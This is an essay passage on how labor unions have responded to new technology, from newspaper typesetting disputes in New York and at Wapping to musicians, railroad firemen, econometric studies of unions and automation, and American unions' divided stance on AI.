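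Eisen replied the following year in *Union response to changes in printing technology*. He was not a neutral observer, since he was research director of the Newspaper Guild, one of the unions under criticism. In his view, the ITU had prepared its members well for each new machine, and this policy failed only when computers eliminated typesetting altogether. After that, he argued, the union could not credibly claim work that reporters did at their own keyboards, and could only save as many jobs as possible and get the best compensation for those it could not save.

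The record supports Eisen on training. The ITU opened a $2 million school in Colorado Springs in January 1962, paid for entirely by the union, and by 1971 more than 2,000 printers had completed courses there. Its instructors also developed cost-saving equipment that the union rented to employers. Eisen is less convincing when he plays down friction between the unions. In the mid-1960s the Guild had helped break an ITU strike in Toronto, and the ITU had done the same to the Guild in Albany. But New York's unions were about as united in 1962-63 as they ever would be, and that did not stop the technology either.

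*Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets* (Dertouzos and Quinn 1985), a RAND paper, examined the bargains that newspapers struck when they introduced computerized typesetting. It suggests that union structure mattered less than Wallace thought, at least for compensation. Displaced workers were likely to receive some compensation if they had long-term contractual relationships with their employers, regardless of how they had organized or whether they faced a powerful conglomerate. Such institutional and market conditions could still affect the form of the compensation.

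Dertouzos and Quinn conclude that workers have little incentive to resist new technology. Their finding does not support so broad a conclusion, since publishers may have paid because they expected resistance. New York's printers would probably not have won lifetime guarantees if they had welcomed the first computer in 1964.

Detroit, like New York, had such guarantees. About 90 workers there still had them in the late 1990s, when a new contract offered each $70,000 to retire early, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). By then the ITU was part of the CWA, which it had joined in 1987 after failing to merge with the Guild in 1983, according to CWA's *Printing, Publishing and Media Workers*.

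### Wapping

Eisen finished his reply in October 1985, warning that Wallace had judged Britain too soon. He added a postscript about Rupert Murdoch before the reply went to press.

Murdoch's company, News International, published The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World. Two print unions, the National Graphical Association (NGA) and the larger SOGAT, decided who filled each production job and how many people worked each shift. They had defended that control in a year-long dispute at Times Newspapers, partly over whether journalists could type directly into the computerized typesetting system. The previous owner gave way in 1979 so that it could sell the papers to Murdoch.

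Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* describes how the company prepared to do without them. It equipped a new plant at Wapping, two miles from the old newspaper district of Fleet Street, and told the unions that the work there was for a new title, The London Post. The electricians' union, the EETPU, was secretly negotiating to supply the whole workforce, but it assured the print unions that its members were only installing and testing equipment. In early September 1985 someone smuggled out a dummy copy of The Sun that electricians had printed there.

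News International then demanded complete control over staffing and a ban on strikes. The print unions struck on January 24, 1986, and the next day the company dismissed all 5,500 strikers. Its lawyers had advised that it could avoid redundancy pay under the Employment Act of 1982 if it dismissed everyone on strike. According to *The Wapping Dispute*, a summary by the TUC, Britain's union federation, 670 new printers did work that had taken 6,800 people on Fleet Street. Most of Murdoch's journalists crossed the picket lines, although their union had told them not to.

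The unions could still try to stop the papers from reaching readers. Rail unions had promised to help them, so the company sent the papers by road. In the first weeks mass pickets delayed the trucks badly enough to hurt revenue, and Murdoch went to the Home Secretary and the Prime Minister. After that, police sealed off nearby streets and let the trucks ignore traffic laws. Police made 1,262 arrests during the dispute.

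SOGAT also told its members at newspaper wholesalers to refuse to handle Murdoch's papers. The law now prohibited such secondary action, in which workers at one company put pressure on another. In February the High Court fined the union £25,000 and seized its assets. SOGAT called off the boycott in May to recover its assets, and the strike ended in February 1987.

### Was the defeat inevitable?

Many historians of the dispute think the unions could not have won, but Blissett, a former union officer, argues that they missed two chances. One was in September 1985, when Murdoch was short of money after buying Twentieth Century Fox and was not yet ready to print without the unions. The other was the boycott, which worked in London, Glasgow and Liverpool but failed in much of the country. News International managers told him that the company would have had to negotiate if the boycott had been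 nationwide.

He blames both failures largely on personal hatreds. SOGAT's general secretary, Brenda Dean, and the union's representatives at News International distrusted each other so deeply that they never spoke frankly about an unofficial strike. Dean and the head of the NGA, Tony Dubbins, were barely speaking by the end.

Blissett makes a good case that the unions had more leverage in 1985 than they used, but his claim that personal dislike was the main reason they didn't use it is less convincing. He interviewed 85 people from the unions but only two News International managers, mostly years afterward, and people who have lost a fight often blame their own leaders. Members also had doubts. At one meeting in September, machine-room workers rejected an immediate 24-hour strike by 520 votes to 306, and some feared that the company would dismiss them. Even in the better outcome Blissett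 describes, most of the jobs would have gone, though the unions would have kept their recognition and members would have had severance pay or a transfer to Wapping.

### Why New York paid and London dismissed

The biggest difference was timing. The New York Times bought its printers' consent in 1974, when it would still need them to produce the paper for another four years. News International had a finished plant and a trained workforce before the strike began, so it had little reason to pay for consent. Timing doesn't explain why the Daily News also paid, since it had just shown that it could manage without its printers. It may have preferred a permanent settlement to an indefinite fight with all the unions it still depended on, but that is a guess.

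British law made dismissal cheap and the boycott expensive, but that can't be the whole explanation, because American employers could also permanently replace workers who struck over pay or conditions. The unions' own choices also mattered. Big Six voted almost 25 to 1 to accept the trade when it was offered. SOGAT had drawn up a national policy of exchanging flexible working for job security, but its production branches at News International helped wreck it. During the strike, members twice voted down offers that included redundancy pay. When the unions finally gave in, the company said it would honor the last of those offers, so the strikers could still claim some money, though they had lost their jobs and their unions had lost recognition.

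At Murdoch's Australian company, by contrast, the printing union negotiated the move to new plants, kept its recognition and won large severance payments for members who left voluntarily.

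## Have unions stopped or slowed technology in other industries?

Unions in other industries have seldom stopped a technology, and the best-known American attempt lasted 27 months. More often, they have accepted new technology and bargained over jobs and pay. Statistical studies, which cover far more workplaces than the famous disputes, suggest that strong unions speed up some kinds of investment and slow others.

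### Musicians, firemen and screenwriters

On August 1, 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered his members to stop making records because radio stations and jukeboxes were using them in place of live musicians. Six months later he demanded a royalty on every record, which the union would spend on unemployed musicians. Decca agreed first. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) says RCA and Columbia followed in November 1944 because they were losing sales to companies that had signed. The royalties started at a quarter of a cent per record, Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported. The fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians roughly $100 each to play free concerts. Congress outlawed such union-run funds in 1947, but after a second recording ban in 1948 the union won a replacement fund that it managed jointly with employers.

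RCA made its first new record the day after it signed. Even during the ban, radio stations could play the records they owned, and companies sold stockpiled recordings. Mars, writing in the magazine of Local 802 AFM, the union's New York local, calls the strike an overwhelming success. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), which the local published two months later, objects that the ban cost recording musicians millions of dollars in wages and that the royalties went to the fund instead of to the people who had played.

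Railroad firemen tended the boilers of steam locomotives, a job that diesels eliminated. The railroads nevertheless agreed in 1937 to put a fireman on almost every diesel, when they owned 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Diesels had replaced steam by about 1960, but firemen were still aboard. The unions argued that the engineer needed a lookout and someone to make repairs while the train was moving, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co* (1966). A federal arbitration board disagreed in 1963 and let the union keep firemen on only a tenth of freight and yard jobs. About 18,000 firemen lost their jobs over the next two years, by the railroads' count, though those with more than ten years' service could stay.

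A 1972 agreement turned the remaining firemen's jobs into training positions for engineers. Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985) recommended eliminating the job through attrition and called its survival for 22 years after the arbitration "a tribute to their bargaining efforts." The firemen made diesels more expensive to run but did not stop railroads from using them.

Hollywood's film and television writers struck on May 2, 2023, and reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. One of their demands was that the output of artificial intelligence (AI) should not count as "literary material" or "source material," terms that affect a writer's pay and credit. August explained this demand in *My history with AI* (2023) while serving on the negotiating committee. The writers won this, so a studio cannot hand a writer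 an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material and cannot require writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the company consents, according to the Writers Guild of America's guide *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

The guild's 2026 contract took only weeks to negotiate, Fortune (2026) reported, and members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456. It keeps the earlier AI terms until May 2030. It also requires companies to notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, according to the WGA's summary. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but it cannot veto the license and is not guaranteed a fee.

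### Do workers need the government on their side?

No union has ever done more than slow a new technology, according to Railway Age's *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size*. But the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* that guilds, the older associations of craftsmen who controlled a trade, could block machines because rulers feared unrest and sided with them. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of the book, notes that Emperor Francis I of Austria stopped factory construction in Vienna and banned imports of new technology in the early nineteenth century. Frey wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that guilds in Shanghai opposed a steam cotton mill so fiercely in 1876 that local officials refused to support the company.

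In Frey's account, British governments were the first to side with the innovators, after a new commercial class gained influence. The Luddites had good reason to object. Frey and Rahbari note in *Automation and its enemies* that the workers who fought mechanization did not share in its early gains, although it made people richer in the long run. But the Luddites had little political power, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking knitting machines punishable by death.

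The musicians are the best evidence against Frey's argument, because they won even though much of the federal government opposed them. The Justice Department sued to end the recording ban, the War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work, and in October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban. He refused, and the last big companies signed the next month. Petrillo had an advantage the Luddites lacked, because nobody could make new records without musicians. New York's printers had similar leverage over their newspapers until 1974.

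Frey could reply that the government had already helped the musicians. A court threw out the Justice Department's suit because the Norris-LaGuardia Act restricted injunctions in labor disputes, and Congress later outlawed the fund that the strike had won. The case of the railroad firemen fits his argument more closely. A spokesman for three railroads told the Senate that minimum-crew laws in 13 states protected about 26% of firemen's positions in freight and yard service, and federal arbitration ended many of the others.

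As the FEPS review acknowledges, the countries in Frey's older examples that banned machines were often poor for other reasons too, so it is hard to tell how much the bans mattered. It seems safest to say that workers who can stop production can win a delay or a payment without government support, but usually need that support to win a lasting ban. The East Coast dockworkers' contractual ban on fully automated terminals may be an exception, although employers give up less by accepting it if those terminals are unprofitable.

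### What unions do to jobs and hiring

Histories of famous disputes leave out the workplaces where a union changed an employer's plans without a fight. Simple comparisons of unionized workplaces with others can also mislead, because unionized ones tend to be larger and might have bought different equipment even without a union.

*Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (Kostøl and Svarstad, 2023) uses changes in Norway's tax rules for union members to study unions' effect on technology. The tax changes affected how many people joined for reasons unrelated to technology at a particular workplace. The paper covers every workplace and worker in Norway from 2000 to 2014, and classifies workers as routine or non-routine by the estimated probability that automation could replace them.

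Unions raised the pay of routine workers, who are the most exposed to automation, relative to that of non-routine workers. This narrowed pay gaps, since routine workers usually earn less, but it also reduced employers' relative demand for them. Pay did not explain the whole effect on the mix of jobs. That fits theories in which a union bargains over employment as well as wages, so the employer keeps more people than it would choose to at the agreed wage. The study has data on occupations but not on equipment, so it cannot show whether a machine or an outside contractor took over the work.

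People who never get hired can also lose out. In *Unions and Automation Risk* (2023), economists followed individual establishments over time and found that automation can lead them to hire more junior and unskilled production workers. At unionized establishments, this extra hiring disappeared. The economists infer that unions have reason to protect existing workers whom automation would hurt. New York's printers did much the same when they gave up jobs for future entrants in exchange for lifetime jobs for themselves. But hiring figures do not show what a union wanted. A unionized plant that pays well can also attract experienced applicants, and it might then hire fewer beginners even if the union had no view on whom to hire.

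### Why strong unions can lead to more robots

Presidente (2019), in *Institutions, Hold Up and Automation*, compared the use of industrial robots in 35 mostly rich countries in the OECD. Countries whose constitutions guarantee the right to form unions had 0.6 more robots per thousand workers than the others, slightly more than the gap between Italy and the United States. Presidente looked at constitutions because most of these guarantees are much older than the robot data, so robots are unlikely to have caused them. The guarantee accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in robots per worker, after allowing for income, education and population.

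Presidente's explanation is the hold-up problem, in which one side of a bargain can demand more once the other has spent money it cannot get back. Suppose a machine costs $10 million, will earn $12 million after ordinary wages, and would sell for only $2 million second-hand. Buying it looks worthwhile, but after installing it, the employer would rather accept any amount above $2 million than shut down and sell, which leaves $10 million to bargain over. If the workers win half of that in higher pay, the employer gets $7 million and loses $3 million on the purchase.

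An employer who expects this will not buy the machine. It may instead pay $11 million for robots that also earn $12 million but need hardly any workers. The robots would have been the worse investment without the union, but now they would make the employer $1 million, while the machine would lose it $3 million.

The data fit this account. Highly unionized countries have a larger lead in robots in industries where equipment is hard to resell. For equipment as a whole, the pattern is the reverse. So bargaining power seems to encourage the use of machines that replace workers and discourage the use of machines that require workers to run them.

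The constitutional test is less convincing as evidence about unions specifically. Countries that guarantee union rights may also restrict dismissals or protect workers in other ways, any of which could make robots attractive. Presidente marked the 2019 draft as preliminary, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the mechanism.

### New products and new processes

Unions may care what kind of technology an employer introduces. A new product tends to create work, while a labor-saving process reduces it. A union may accept a process it dislikes if a new product comes with it. Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021), in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation*, tested this using surveys of private workplaces in Britain in 2011 and Norway in 2012, in which managers reported what they had introduced over the previous two years.

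Workplaces without union bargaining had about a 22% chance of introducing both a new product and new technology. Local bargaining raised the chance by 8 to 10 percentage points, after allowing for size, industry, market conditions and skills. In Norway, where many workplaces have only industry-wide bargaining, that kind of bargaining made no difference.

Unions may be more common at workplaces that innovate anyway. To check, Bryson and Dale-Olsen used membership of an employers' association to predict which workplaces had bargaining. The effect stayed at about 10 points in Norway but fell to 2 in Britain, where membership was a poor predictor. This method works only if employers' associations do not themselves help members innovate, which is doubtful. The British question also counted upgraded computers as new technology, so some of the "labor-saving" innovations may have saved little labor.

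American studies have been less favorable to unions. Bryson and Dale-Olsen cite work by Bradley and colleagues, who found that companies produced fewer and lower-quality patents after their workers unionized, and moved research away from states where unions were winning recognition. Doucouliagos and Laroche combined the results of 28 studies and found that unions were associated with less innovation overall, especially in countries with lightly regulated labor markets, although the link has weakened over time. Addison and colleagues found no such harm in Germany.

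### Labor conflict in the Rust Belt

The Rust Belt, the manufacturing region around the Great Lakes, had 51% of American manufacturing jobs in 1950 and 33% in 2000. *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt* (Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian, 2023) attributes about half of this fall to conflict between workers and employers. From 1958 to 1977, the average manufacturing industry there had a major strike or lockout in 19% of years, compared with 3% in the rest of the country. Until 1980, the region's manufacturing workers also earned 11 to 13% more than workers of similar age and education elsewhere.

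Alder and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate how much this mattered. In the model, a union demands extra pay without knowing how productive the firm is that year. If the firm refuses, a strike stops production until an arbitrator divides the output. Firms invest a fixed share of their profits, so both strikes and higher pay leave less for investment. Productivity then grows more slowly than in other regions, even if nobody opposes new machines, and customers buy from firms elsewhere.

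| | Fall in the Rust Belt's share of manufacturing jobs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1950–2000 | 18 |
| Model with labor conflict and foreign competition | 10 |
| Model with labor conflict only | 9 |
| Model with foreign competition only | 1 |

*Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025), a Mercatus Center review of 147 studies, concluded that powerful unions caused 55% of the Rust Belt's decline. That figure comes from the version of the model that also includes foreign competition. Attributing it entirely to unions also leaves out employers' part in the conflict. Rust Belt factories were less than twice as unionized as factories elsewhere but had about seven times as many major stoppages, and historians trace the hostility to violent battles over union recognition in the 1930s.

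The timing supports Alder and colleagues, since the region's decline slowed in the 1980s, when strikes and the pay gap also fell. But their model can attribute the decline only to the causes it includes. Alder and colleagues mention a rival paper by Yoon that attributes the decline to rapid technological change, and others have pointed to cheaper transport. Their result also depends heavily on the assumption about profits. If firms with expensive workers invest more in replacing them, as Presidente argues, conflict would do less damage to productivity. The region's falling share reflects manufacturing jobs moving to other states, so the country did not lose all the jobs the Rust Belt lost.

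### How all of these findings can be true

The studies measure different things, and one union could produce several of their results at once. It might raise the pay of routine workers and protect those already employed. The employer might respond by hiring fewer people and buying robots, while putting off other investments whose returns the union could claim.

An employer's next step depends on its alternatives. Rust Belt employers could build plants in states with weaker unions, and more than 90% of the region's loss had happened by the mid-1980s, before robots were widespread. A Norwegian employer has less chance of escaping unions within the country, where 72% of private workplaces had a union agreement in Bryson and Dale-Olsen's survey. Its local rivals probably face similar terms, so it loses less by sharing the gains from a new product.

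Relations between unions and employers also matter, because an employer will invest more readily if it trusts the union not to reopen the agreement after the machine is installed. That may be why local bargaining is associated with innovation in Norway and strikes with decline around the Great Lakes, though no study here tests the two explanations against each other.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

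Unions now represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers in the United States, down from a peak of about 35% in 1954, according to Marty Manley, a former union organizer writing for American Compass. Most employers can therefore adopt AI without bargaining with a union. Under American law, unions generally bargain with one company at a time, and a company that agrees to limits on technology risks losing business to rivals that have not. Manley thinks unions have had more influence where their agreements cover an industry's leading companies, as in car manufacturing and Hollywood.

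Unions also have to bargain before they know what a technology will do. Manley gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run and so encouraged banks to open more branches. The number of American bank tellers doubled to about 600,000 between 1970 and 2010. Then online banking reduced the need for branches, and by 2024 there were about 347,000 full-time tellers. A union that fought cash machines in 1970 would have fought the wrong technology. AI adds to this uncertainty because it can do non-routine mental work, whereas much of the research on unions and automation concerns robots and routine jobs.

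American unions also disagree about whether to oppose AI. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how building AI data centers has become a major source of work for electricians, carpenters and plumbers. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. An electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices, and construction unions have lobbied against state and national limits on data centers. Their national coalition announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. The American Federation of Teachers has also joined with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

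About seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, but Mills Rodrigo writes that national labor leaders have been reluctant to side with them because of these divisions. The disagreement became public in August, when the political coordinator of the Virginia local urged *New York Times* readers to support data centers. In September, the president of an office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against the centers because of the technology they make possible.
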